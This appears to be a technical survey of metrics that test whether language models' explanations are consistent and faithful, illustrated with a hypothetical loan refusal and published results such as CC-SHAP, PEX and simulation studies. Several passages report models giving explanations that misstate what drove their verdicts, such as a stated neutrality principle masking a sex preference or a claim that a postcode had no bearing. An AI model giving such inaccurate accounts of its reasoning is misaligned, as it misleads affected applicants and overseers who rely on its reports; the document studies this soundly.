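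Chen and colleagues report a case in which the explanation clearly didn't cause the low consistency score. LLaMA-2-13B was asked whether one superhero film came out after another, and it explained its answer with the two release dates. It scored 0.06. After fine-tuning, it gave practically the same explanation but scored 0.95, because its answers to the related questions had changed.

Hase and Potts found the same effect across whole datasets. They trained gpt-oss-120b to write chains of thought that would let a simulator predict the model's answers. On everyday moral judgements and legal questions, the simulator became more accurate, but so did a second simulator that couldn't see the reasoning. Only by comparing the two could they tell that the model's answers had become easier to predict and that its explanations hadn't caused the improvement.

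Some mismatches occur because a model's answers are unstable. A model that changes its answer when only the wording of a question changes will produce mismatches however accurate its explanations are. Chen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-13B on exact paraphrases of the original questions, where a reader should expect the same answer. The model gave the expected answer 73.7% of the time, slightly less often than on related questions.

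Repeating each case helps to separate the causes. Mayne and colleagues took one output per input, so a single unlucky sample could count against an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each prompt and measure how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

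Their test counts an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by at most 15. It ignores changes in between. In the loan case, a model that approved the file with the different postcode in 2 of 30 runs would still be broadly consistent with E1, but approving it in 28 of 30 would be a real mismatch with E1.

Karvonen and colleagues used the test on causes proposed by an investigating agent, not on models' explanations of themselves. They mainly asked whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to predict the effect of an edit. None of the three tools did better than reading the transcript alone, which suggests that such predictions are hard even with more information than an explanation provides.

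The pattern of a model's verdicts can sometimes suggest that its explanation is wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A preference for saving the women would account for both verdicts, whereas the stated principle accounts for only the first. One would need more such pairs, and several samples of each, to be confident of this.

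### Giving the explanation to another model

So far, the reader of an explanation has predicted what the original model will do. Pal and colleagues instead have the reader decide the case. They give one model's chain of thought to other models working on the same case and compare their answers.

A chain of thought often states its conclusion, which the other models could copy, so the researchers first had a separate model remove explicit answers. They tested five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 questions that required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Agreement between the models was 25% at baseline and rose to 66% when they shared a chain of thought. In a second test, where models had to work out the instruction behind a set of examples, it rose from 54% to 62%.

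Some of this agreement was on wrong answers. gpt-oss-20b answered 43% of the clinical questions correctly with its own reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model. A flawed explanation can therefore lead several models to the same wrong answer. If a bank asked three models to confirm a refusal, it would learn little from their agreement if all three had first read the same explanation.

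Training can widen the gap between agreement and accuracy. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a small DeepSeek model at the clinical calculations, then gave its reasoning to the other five models. Their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, while their average accuracy went from 30% to 29%. With a second model, from the Llama family, both agreement and accuracy rose.

In a survey, 15 researchers in computing and healthcare also tended to prefer the chains of thought that produced more agreement. The survey covered only four sources of explanations, and participants rated how clear the reasoning was, which is close to rating its plausibility. Neither the ratings nor the agreement shows what led the first model to its answer. A model could base its verdict on the postcode and write E1 afterwards, and every other model given E1 could still refuse because of the debt.

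## Does the explanation rest on the same grounds as the decision?

A second group of metrics compares a single explanation with the decision it accompanies. Some measure whether the same parts of the file led to both the refusal and the explanation, and others measure whether the explanation makes the refusal more likely.

### Tests that compare outputs

Researchers often test for faithfulness by editing what the model reads. In one test, a helper model inserts words into the case. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Another adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model follows it. A third puts a mistake into the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, researchers conclude that it didn't depend on the reasoning.

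Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which they call self-consistency. None of the tests measures the process inside the model that produced the verdict. A model might compute its answers and its explanations with different parameters and still produce outputs that agree. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

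Even a failed test is weaker evidence than it seems. An inserted word may change the verdict only by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that leaves the word out could then be accurate and still fail.

The tests also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a dataset of sentence pairs, between 1% and 65% of one Llama 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test. Some tests examine explanations written after the answer and others examine chains of thought, but the range was still 1% to 58% among the chain-of-thought tests alone. GPT-2, a much weaker model, always passed the hint test and never passed the mistake test, because the edits hardly affected its output. The researchers had no explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful, so they could only compare the tests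 with one another.

Researchers still use the old label, "faithfulness". In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) measure how "faithfulness" changes when a model's parameters are stored in fewer bits. They use the hint test and CC-SHAP, which its creators, Parcalabescu and Frank, describe as a measure of self-consistency.

### CC-SHAP on a three-word file

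CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the verdict with how much it contributes to the explanation. It measures these contributions with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of word j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of words, v(S) is the probability of the output when the model sees only the words in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In other words, the value is a weighted average of what the word adds to every combination of the others.

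Suppose we shorten the applicant's file to three words, one each for the debt, the accounts and the postcode. We hide different words and note the probability of "refuse":

| Words the model sees | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| debt | 0.40 |
| accounts | 0.30 |
| postcode | 0.70 |
| debt, accounts | 0.40 |
| debt, postcode | 0.90 |
| accounts, postcode | 0.70 |
| all three | 0.90 |

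The debt adds 0.10 when the postcode is hidden and 0.20 when it is visible, which averages to 0.15. The postcode adds 0.40 or 0.50, which averages to 0.45, and the accounts add nothing. Together the contributions come to 0.60, the difference between the first row and the last. Dividing each by the sum of their absolute values gives the verdict's profile: 0.25 for debt, 0 for accounts and 0.75 for postcode. (A word that lowered the probability of "refuse" would have a negative share.)

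To get the explanation's profile, the method repeats the calculation for every token of the explanation and averages the results. Suppose the explanation is just "debt, accounts". If the first word has the profile (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the second has (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

The last step is one minus the cosine distance between the two profiles, which is simply their cosine similarity:

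(0.25 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1) / (0.79 × 0.65) = 0.39.

The score ranges from −1 to 1. An explanation with the profile (0.2, 0, 0.8), which depends mainly on the postcode, would score almost 1.

The calculation doesn't use the meaning of the explanation. If a decision depends mainly on the postcode, the explanation "The postcode had no bearing on this decision" could also depend mainly on the postcode and score close to 1, although it is false. "Too few accounts" and "too many accounts" could get the same score because both depend on the same word in the file.

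Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times with seven of the models. The CC-SHAP scores barely changed, even when the explanations differed, because the input contributions were almost the same. Parcalabescu and Frank see this as an advantage over the other tests, whose results varied much more, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which of several explanations is best.

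On the sentence pairs, the average score for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 across the 11 models. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training, but larger models did not score consistently higher than smaller ones.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) adapted CC-SHAP to emails and got very different figures. Two Llama models scored 0.95 to 0.98 but recognised only 30% to 40% of the phishing emails. A third model, WizardLM-2, recognised 80% and scored 0.12 to 0.19. The test had only 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones, so it shows little more than that a model can score high while missing most of the phishing emails. One of the Llama models was the Llama 2 model that averaged −0.11 on the sentence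 pairs, but the two papers used different tasks and implementations, so their scores are not comparable.

### Order instead of size

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which limits how many explanations a study can cover. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* replaces Shapley values with two methods that need less computation. LIME hides random selections of words, here 500 times, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output's probability from the words left visible. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) moves the input in steps from a blank to the real text and measures how strongly the output responds to small changes along the way. The study used these methods to build the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, which contains over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations by two Llama 3 models. Each answer has five explanations, all written after it.

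Cosine similarity hardly separated the five. On one set of common-sense questions, with the larger model and LIME, the lowest-scoring explanation averaged 0.077 and the highest 0.087. The study therefore recommends Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the contributions:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and d the difference between a word's two ranks. By this measure, the lowest-scoring explanation averaged 0.05 and the highest 0.32.

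In the loan example, the order for the verdict is postcode, debt, accounts, and the order for the explanation is debt, accounts, postcode. The differences in rank are 2, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5, compared with a cosine of 0.39.

Random rankings also spread widely, so a wider spread alone does not make rank correlation the better measure. For an input of 40 words, the best and worst of five random rankings would differ in rank correlation by about 0.37 on average. Rank correlation also gives the order of two trivial words the same weight as the order of two important ones. If the verdict's profile is (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and the explanation's is (0.90, 0.04, 0.06), the cosine is above 0.99 but ρ is only 0.5.

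The study does give an example where the ranking makes sense. A model answered "windy" to a question about sails. Its highest-ranked explanation (0.25) was about wind filling the sails, while the lowest-ranked (0.08) emphasized calm seas instead.

Right and wrong answers scored almost the same. With LIME, the average difference was at most 0.011 on either measure, and wrong answers sometimes scored higher. Like simulation precision, the score is almost no help in telling whether an answer is right.

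A more serious problem is that the result depends on how the contributions are calculated. LIME and LIG ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, though the study calls this moderate agreement. A researcher who used LIME to find a model's most consistent explanation would therefore probably choose a different one with LIG.

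The study also trained models to write higher-scoring explanations, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one output in each pair. For the larger model on the common-sense questions, the mean rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, or to 0.20 when the original model still gave the answers. Training on only the best explanations, without the worst for contrast, lowered it to 0.11. The gains largely disappeared when the study measured contributions with a different method from the one used in training. With a Qwen model, the worst explanations improved only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

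### PEX: does the explanation support the verdict?

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from the idea that an explanation of a verdict should not support the opposite verdict equally well. In their example, GPT-4 justified calling a hotel review genuine by pointing to its very positive language, and gave the same reason when asked to justify calling it fake.

Their metric, PEX (short for "prediction-explanation consistency"), measures how far an explanation shifts the model towards its verdict:

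PEX = log[P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log[P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)].

Here q is the case, e the explanation, a the verdict and ¬a the opposite verdict. The first term is the log-odds of the verdict when the model reads the case with the explanation, and the second is the log-odds without the explanation.

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80 from the file alone and 0.95 after reading E1. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.95/0.05) − log(0.80/0.20) = 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.56. A sentence such as "We have considered the application carefully" would probably leave the probability at 0.80 and so score 0. An explanation that lowered the probability to 0.60 would score −0.98, even though the model would still favour refusal.

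Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if its PEX score is above 2 and inconsistent if it is below 0, so E1 falls in between. PEX measures whether the stated reasons would persuade the model rather than whether they did, so E1 could still score high if the real reason for the refusal was the postcode. In that case, E1 has a PEX score of 1.56 but a CC-SHAP score of only 0.39.

They tested three open models on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon, some genuine and some fake. They first fine-tuned the models to classify the reviews, because two of the models did little better than guessing without this. The share of explanations that scored below 0 was 62% for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral.

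These figures may exaggerate the problem. If a model is 99% sure of its verdict, an explanation that leaves it 98% sure scores −0.70 and counts as inconsistent. The fine-tuning used reviews without any explanation attached, so adding almost any text might have made the models less certain. For Mistral on the hotel reviews, even the highest-scoring explanation sampled for each review averaged −2.1. Scoring irrelevant text the same way would show how much of the drop is unrelated to the reasons given.

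The wording of the prompt matters as well. Zhao and Daumé scored the explanations with three prompt formats and compared the resulting rankings. They describe the scores as relatively robust, but for Mistral the rank correlation between two of the formats was only 0.21 to 0.33. (This is Kendall's version, in which a correlation of 0.3 means that the formats put 65% of pairs of explanations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.)

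DPO raised the average PEX score for all three models. Zhao and Daumé used a form of simulation to test whether the explanations had also become more faithful. A student model learned to imitate the original model's verdicts from 10 or 20 examples with explanations, then predicted its verdicts on new reviews without explanations. Students trained on the higher-scoring explanations did better in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 9.7 points of F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

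The improvement shows that the explanations as a group had become better teaching material, but not which ones were faithful. A student might also learn from a remark about fake reviews even if the remark had played no part in the original verdict.

### Cited factors against measured contributions

CC-SHAP and PEX do not directly measure whether the reasons named in the explanation affected the decision, which is what an applicant is most likely to ask. A researcher can check this by extracting the cited factors and comparing them with the factors that contributed most. E1 cites debt and accounts, while the two largest contributions came from the postcode and the debt, so the Jaccard index is 1/3. Unlike CC-SHAP, this comparison can also expose the false claim that the postcode did not affect the decision.

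Two studies of financial data make a similar comparison using SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four open models estimate the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay or that a finance worker's licence would expire. They also asked each model whether a given feature, such as annual income, has a positive, negative or neutral effect. They compared each answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.

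Average agreement ranged from 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. Asking for a short rationale along with the reply raised every model's average by 2 to 8 points. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged the features by their names. For example, a model might assume that a feature called "profit" has a positive effect, regardless of how it actually uses the figure.

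But the models answered these questions about features in general, without seeing a case, so their replies did not explain particular predictions. A feature can raise the risk for one company and lower it for another. The models were also poor at the tasks, so some of the SHAP values may reflect erratic predictions more than a consistent way of using a feature.

The second study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), used loan records from LendingClub and examined two features. Three models replied that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values matched this reply for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B the ratio's contribution became positive at high ratios. If this model refused a heavily indebted applicant and cited the debt, it would be naming a factor that had counted in the applicant's favour. For the second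 feature, the lender's own credit grade, the replies matched the SHAP values for all three models.

### What the metrics need and what they assume

| Metric | Model output needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | probabilities of the tokens in the verdict and the explanation | many, about four minutes per example |
| Rank correlation with LIME | the same | 500 partial inputs for each output |
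| PEX | probabilities of the verdict and its opposite | two |
| Stated effects against SHAP values | a numerical verdict, which the model can write out | about 440 per case |

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, and hundreds of queries per case are expensive. Partly for these reasons, the studies scored only open models, all from 2024 or earlier. PEX needs few queries, but Zhao and Daumé tested it only on cases with two possible verdicts. Comparing features with SHAP values works without token probabilities, but AlMarri and colleagues needed about 1.32 million model calls to test four models on 250 cases from each of three datasets.

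Methods that hide parts of the input all assume that the model's response to an incomplete input shows how it handles the complete one. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden parts. LIME used a blank token, while AlMarri and colleagues used values from five typical cases. They warn that other values could change the contributions they calculated.

Shapley values also assume that the same input always gives the same output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when researchers calculate them from sampled text instead of token probabilities. The calculation uses the value of each combination of words several times, adding it in some places and subtracting it in others. If the model gives a different output each time, these values no longer cancel out. In the three-word file, suppose the postcode alone gives 0.70 when we calculate the postcode's contribution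 but 0.64 when we calculate the other two. The contributions then add up to 0.62 instead of 0.60, and the accounts receive 0.01 even though they have no effect.

Naudot and colleagues store the first result for each combination and reuse it, which restores the correct total, but each stored result is still a random draw. CC-SHAP avoids the problem by using token probabilities, but it has to estimate the contributions from a small sample of combinations. For an input of 30 words, it tries 61 of over a billion possible combinations.

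Removing one factor at a time takes the least computation, but the resulting contributions may not add up to the total effect. Suppose an applicant has too much debt and too few accounts. If the bank refuses only applicants with both problems, removing either one reverses the decision, so each gets full credit. If either problem is enough for a refusal, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they split the credit equally in both cases, so they don't show which rule the bank used.

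## Why do the metrics disagree about the same explanations?

The table puts the scores of the four loan explanations side by side, along with the pairs that cause the differences.

| Metric | E1 and E2 (paraphrase) | E1 and E3 (contradiction) | E4 and any other (different reason) | Mean over six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overlap with direction | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.28 |
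| Cosine (assumed) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Two-way entailment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Absence of contradiction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

All five metrics give the paraphrase a high score, but they differ on the contradiction and on E4. The cosine and the absence of contradiction have almost the same mean, even though they score individual pairs very differently. If E3 were another paraphrase of E1, the absence of contradiction would rise from 0.67 to 1, two-way entailment from 0.17 to 0.50, and overlap with direction from 0.28 to 0.50. Topic overlap would stay at 0.50, and the mean cosine would fall slightly.

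Published scores differ in the same way. *Same Text, Different Numbers* reports an average word overlap of 0.15 to 0.31 between models' justifications, but a mean cosine similarity of 0.69 for justifications of sentiment scores. In one case, the two models with the most extreme scores for political risk cited the same feature of the text, which a topic count would record as agreement, but disagreed about whether it was a political risk.

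The choice of metric can also change which model looks most consistent. Among the seven models that Şenol and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini had the most similar reasoning texts from run to run but ranked fourth for how often its runs gave the same answer.

### Which edits move which scores

We can see what a metric responds to by editing an explanation and comparing the result with the original, here E1. An unedited copy would score 1 in every column. For the changed number, both versions state the debt, one as 40,000 and the other as 90,000. For the swapped factor, "two payments were missed last year" replaces the accounts. The generic sentence is "We have considered the application carefully."

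| Edit | Topic overlap | Overlap with direction | ROUGE-1 | Cosine | Two-way entailment | Absence of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (E2) | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed direction (E3) | 1 | 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed number | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | barely falls | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped factor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.54 | falls | 0 | 1 |
| Added generic sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | falls slightly | 0 | 1 |
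| New order of reasons | 1 | 1 | 1 | barely falls | 1 | 1 |

(The two cosines are the values assumed earlier. The other entries in that column are expectations based on the tests of embedding models.)

*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) describes a basic requirement that more similar pairs of arguments should score higher than less similar ones. ROUGE-1 fails this requirement because the paraphrase scores lower than every other edit, including the swapped factor. Cosine similarity fails it for the reversed direction.

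Two-way entailment is too strict about the generic sentence. Its score falls to 0 even though the reasons are the same, because nothing in E1 implies that anyone considered the application carefully. Matching the explanations claim by claim would give 2/3. If the model added the generic sentence to every explanation, the sentence would no longer affect the two-way entailment score.

Reordering an explanation lowers only the scores that depend on order. ROUGE-L, for example, falls to 0.46. Researchers can make the same edits to a few dozen real explanations before comparing models.

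### How aggregation can reverse a ranking

The ranking of two models can also reverse when explanations are compared in the same way but the results are aggregated differently. Suppose each model explains one refusal ten times, and we sort the explanations by reason. Model A gives two reasons five times each. Model B gives one reason seven times and three others once each. Model B is more consistent if we score the share of explanations that give the most common reason (70% against 50%), but Model A is more consistent if we count the different reasons (two against four).

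| Model | Group sizes | Largest share | Agreeing pairs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 0.50 | 20 of 45 (0.44) | 1.00 bit |
| B | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 21 of 45 (0.47) | 1.36 bits |

Model B is more consistent than model A when measured by the share of explanations in the largest group or the share of pairs that agree. It is less consistent by entropy, which rises with the number of groups. B's entropy of 1.36 bits is equivalent to about 2.6 groups of equal size. An applicant who asks twice is slightly more likely to get the same reason from B. But an auditor who has to check every reason has four to check for B and two for A.

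Papers use both plain and normalised entropy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to group responses that share a line of reasoning, then computes plain entropy over the groups. To measure agreement on answers, Shukla and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum for the number of groups and subtract the result from 1. That would give A a score of 1 − 1/1 = 0 and B 1 − 1.36/2 = 0.32, so B would again be the more consistent model. The groups can also change, as they did in Shergadwala's study when the clustering threshold changed.

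### Temperature, number of runs and verdict

Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens shows how much temperature alone can change a score. If each token leads to a different reason, the probability that two runs give the same reason is the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is 0.76 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.47 at 1 and 0.32 at 2. A higher temperature also makes the wording vary more, so it can lower ROUGE and cosine similarity even when the reasons stay the same.

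The number of runs affects some aggregation rules more than others. The table shows the average result for a model that gives one of two reasons with equal probability.

| Runs | Agreeing pairs | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 bits |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.92 bits |
| very many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |

The largest share and the entropy show the small-sample bias described earlier. The share of agreeing pairs is right on average but very imprecise. With three runs, it can only be 0, 1/3 or 1 for any one case. Şenol and colleagues chose three runs because more would cost more and two would give only a single match or mismatch. They consider three enough to detect large instability but too few for precise measurement.

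Changes of verdict can lower the score too. Suppose eight of ten runs refuse the loan and two approve it. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 29 have the same verdict and 16 have different verdicts. If the cosine similarity averages 0.80 for pairs with the same verdict and 0.50 for the others, the overall mean is 0.69. The drop from 0.80 comes entirely from the changes of verdict, which a separate score can measure.

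Comparing only runs with the same verdict avoids this, but it can hide instability, because a model that often changes its verdict could still get a high score on the runs that remain. The share of runs that reached each verdict should therefore appear next to the consistency score. Shukla and colleagues give no overall score if fewer than two runs support the most common answer.

The mix of verdicts can affect how consistent a model's explanations look. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that models' rationales for essay scores from 1 to 6 were more alike for high scores than for low ones. A model that gives more high scores could look more consistent for that reason alone.

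### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each run belongs to nine of them. If nine runs give the same reason and one gives another, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, a score of 0.80. All nine disagreements involve that one run, so the score would have been 1 if it had given the same reason as the others.

The standard formula for independent observations gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/45) = 0.06, which is far too small. A better method, the jackknife, leaves out one run at a time and recalculates the score:

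SE = √{[(n − 1)/n] × Σ(C₋ᵢ − C̄)²},

where C₋ᵢ is the score without run i and C̄ the mean of these scores. Leaving out the odd run gives 1, and leaving out any other gives 28/36 = 0.78. The standard error is therefore √{0.9 × [0.20² + 9 × 0.022²]} = 0.20, more than three times the first figure. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.40 to 1 (a score cannot exceed 1), instead of from 0.68 to 0.92. Even this is rough with only ten runs.

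*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* used a Kruskal-Wallis test to compare the similarity scores of its 44 questions and reports a highly significant difference (H = 670.2). The test assumes independent observations, but all the scores come from the same eight runs, which give 28 scores per question. The difference between kinds of question may well be real, since it is large, but the p-value overstates the evidence for it.

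Most studies report an average over many cases. To get an interval for that average, a researcher resamples whole cases, keeping all the explanations of a case together:

1. Calculate the consistency score of each case.
2. Draw cases at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the drawn cases.
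4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Krippendorff's alpha uses all the cases at once, so the researcher skips step 1 and recalculates alpha for each draw. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,000 resamples for grades on 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Alpha was 0.36 for three human examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 for three language models (interval 0.54 to 0.91).

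These intervals overlap, but the two panels may still differ. The researchers also calculated the difference within each resample, so that both panels were compared on the same answers. The interval for that difference ran from 0.03 to 0.76, which excludes zero. Comparisons between two models' explanations should be paired in the same way.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. The 15 answers came from five candidates and three questions, and most of the human disagreement was about one question. Answers to the same question are not independent either, but three questions are too few to resample.

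### Do the scores match people's judgement?

An interval shows how precise a score is, but not whether the score measures agreement on reasons. Researchers can test this by asking people which explanations give the same reason. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with mathematics in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. People with engineering-related degrees read 80 pairs of correct solutions and judged whether each pair used the same approach. The researchers themselves labelled half of the pairs as using the same approach.

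Two people judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of them. They agreed on 91% of the algebra pairs, but on only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves. GPT-5.2, the automated judge, matched the final labels on 85% of all pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which both people had agreed but only 6 of the 16 disputed ones, so it was reliable mainly where the answer was clear.

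Word overlap and cosine distance did much worse. In one example, two solutions with the same approach looked further apart than two with different approaches, because the second pair shared notation. Small changes, such as writing mx − y + b = 0 instead of y = mx + b, were enough to cause this error. The metrics were also less accurate on problems whose solutions shared a lot of text, such as restated conditions. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) likewise warns that ROUGE-L, BERTScore and embedding similarity reward content that all explanations take from the same input.

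Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2's labels to test the metrics on more solutions, from three models. They checked how often each metric gave a greater distance to a pair of solutions with different approaches than to a pair with the same approach. Cosine distance did worst for all three models, while overlap of two-word sequences did best for two of them. The test compared individual pairs, so aggregation cannot explain the poor results.

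Word overlap also matched human grades better than embeddings did in *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning. Across 45 solutions, the grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference solution, and at 0.32 with embedding similarity. However, the grades measure quality, not whether two solutions give the same reasons. Word overlap may also work better in mathematics and law because they use fixed terms, whereas a loan explanation can describe high debt in many ways.

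Researchers can partly correct for the errors that language models make as judges. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), a judge compared 100 pairs of solutions that people had labelled. It correctly classified 37 of the 50 pairs with the same reasoning and 41 of the 50 with different reasoning. If consistency is scored as the share of pairs judged to have the same reasoning, a model that always gave the same reason would score about 0.74 with this judge, and one that never repeated a reason would score about 0.18. An observed score of 0.60 therefore suggests a true score of (0.60 − 0.18)/(0.74 − 0.18) = 0.75, if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new explanations.

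Desai and colleagues had two people audit their judge on 32 documents, but showed them the groups that the judge had already formed. People may accept a proposed match that they would not have made on their own, so this is a weaker test than comparing the judge's groups with independent labels.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a related test in which people and an entailment classifier inferred a judge's verdict from its rationale. The people and the classifier agreed on 72% of 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu. When the judge's verdict was wrong, people recovered it from 87% of the rationales and the classifier from 70%. On rationales written by people, the classifier was 81% to 88% accurate in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba.

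The instructions to annotators also determine what counts as a match. *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog* (2017) asked people whether two arguments concerned the same facet of an issue, and arguments on opposite sides could qualify. E1 and E3 match by that definition. A metric can therefore agree well with annotators and still miss contradictions, if the annotators judged only whether the arguments were about the same topic.

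### How often people give different reasons

People who agree on a label often give different reasons for it, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard. *LiTEx* (2025) examined 1,002 sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset, each with one label and at least three explanations written by people. An annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds, such as pointing out that the first sentence doesn't mention something, or relying on general knowledge. For 61% of the pairs, the explanations were of more than one kind.

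Explanations can differ even when people highlight the same words. In one example, two people each highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A metric that compared only the highlighted words would give this pair of explanations a perfect score.

A stricter definition of "different" gives a much lower figure. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) counted only cases where people chose the same label for very different reasons, and found 16, about 13% of its dataset.

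*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight kinds to two other datasets, using four annotators from each. The table covers only the items that all four gave the same label.

| Dataset | Pairs with the same kind of reason | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| VariErr | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| LiveNLI | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The two metrics rank the datasets in opposite orders. VariErr's annotators agreed more often on the kind of reason, but their explanations had lower cosine similarity. Some of the agreement is due to chance, because there are only eight kinds of reason and some are associated with particular labels.

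These figures are a reasonable benchmark for explanations from different models, but repeat samples from one model should probably agree more, because much of the human variation comes from differences in annotators' personal habits. One LiveNLI annotator used general knowledge of norms and typical causes in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. It would be fairer to compare repeat samples with one person's explanations of the same case, written some time apart.

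Higher agreement among models than among people is not always better, because it can leave out a defensible view. In the Thai study, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. On one of them, all three examiners accepted the conclusion, but one gave 1 point out of 10 while the others gave 7 and 8. The grading rules did not cover the omission, so both the low score and the higher ones were defensible. Of 26 language models, 22 scored these three answers close to the majority of examiners, and none consistently matched the stricter examiner.

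### Which metric fits which question

| Question | What to compare | How to aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Will an applicant who asks again get the same reasons? | cited factors with direction, or claims matched by entailment | mean over pairs |
| Does the model contradict itself about a file? | probability or label of contradiction | share of cases with at least one contradictory pair |
| How many different reasons does the model give? | groups formed by two-way entailment | number of groups or entropy, adjusted for small samples |
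| Has an update changed how explanations are worded? | ROUGE or cosine, with a baseline | mean over pairs of one old and one new explanation |
| Can a reader predict the verdict on other applicants? | expected and actual verdicts on related cases | share of settled cases that match |
| Do the verdict and the explanation depend on the same parts of the file? | input contributions, as in CC-SHAP | mean over explanations |

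Averaging over pairs of explanations can hide contradictions. If one explanation in ten contradicts the other nine, the average score for absence of contradiction is still 0.80, and averaging over many applicants would hide the contradictions further. Counting the cases with at least one contradiction shows how many applicants contradictions could affect. That count rises with the number of attempts, as does the success rate of a search for contradictions.

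## How far does a consistency score indicate faithfulness?

Suppose a bank has its model write "Debt is high for this income" under every refusal, whatever the cause. The explanations are identical, so they score 1 for factor overlap, cosine similarity and two-way entailment. Each explanation is faithful only if the applicant's debt led to the refusal, but the scores are just as high when it didn't.

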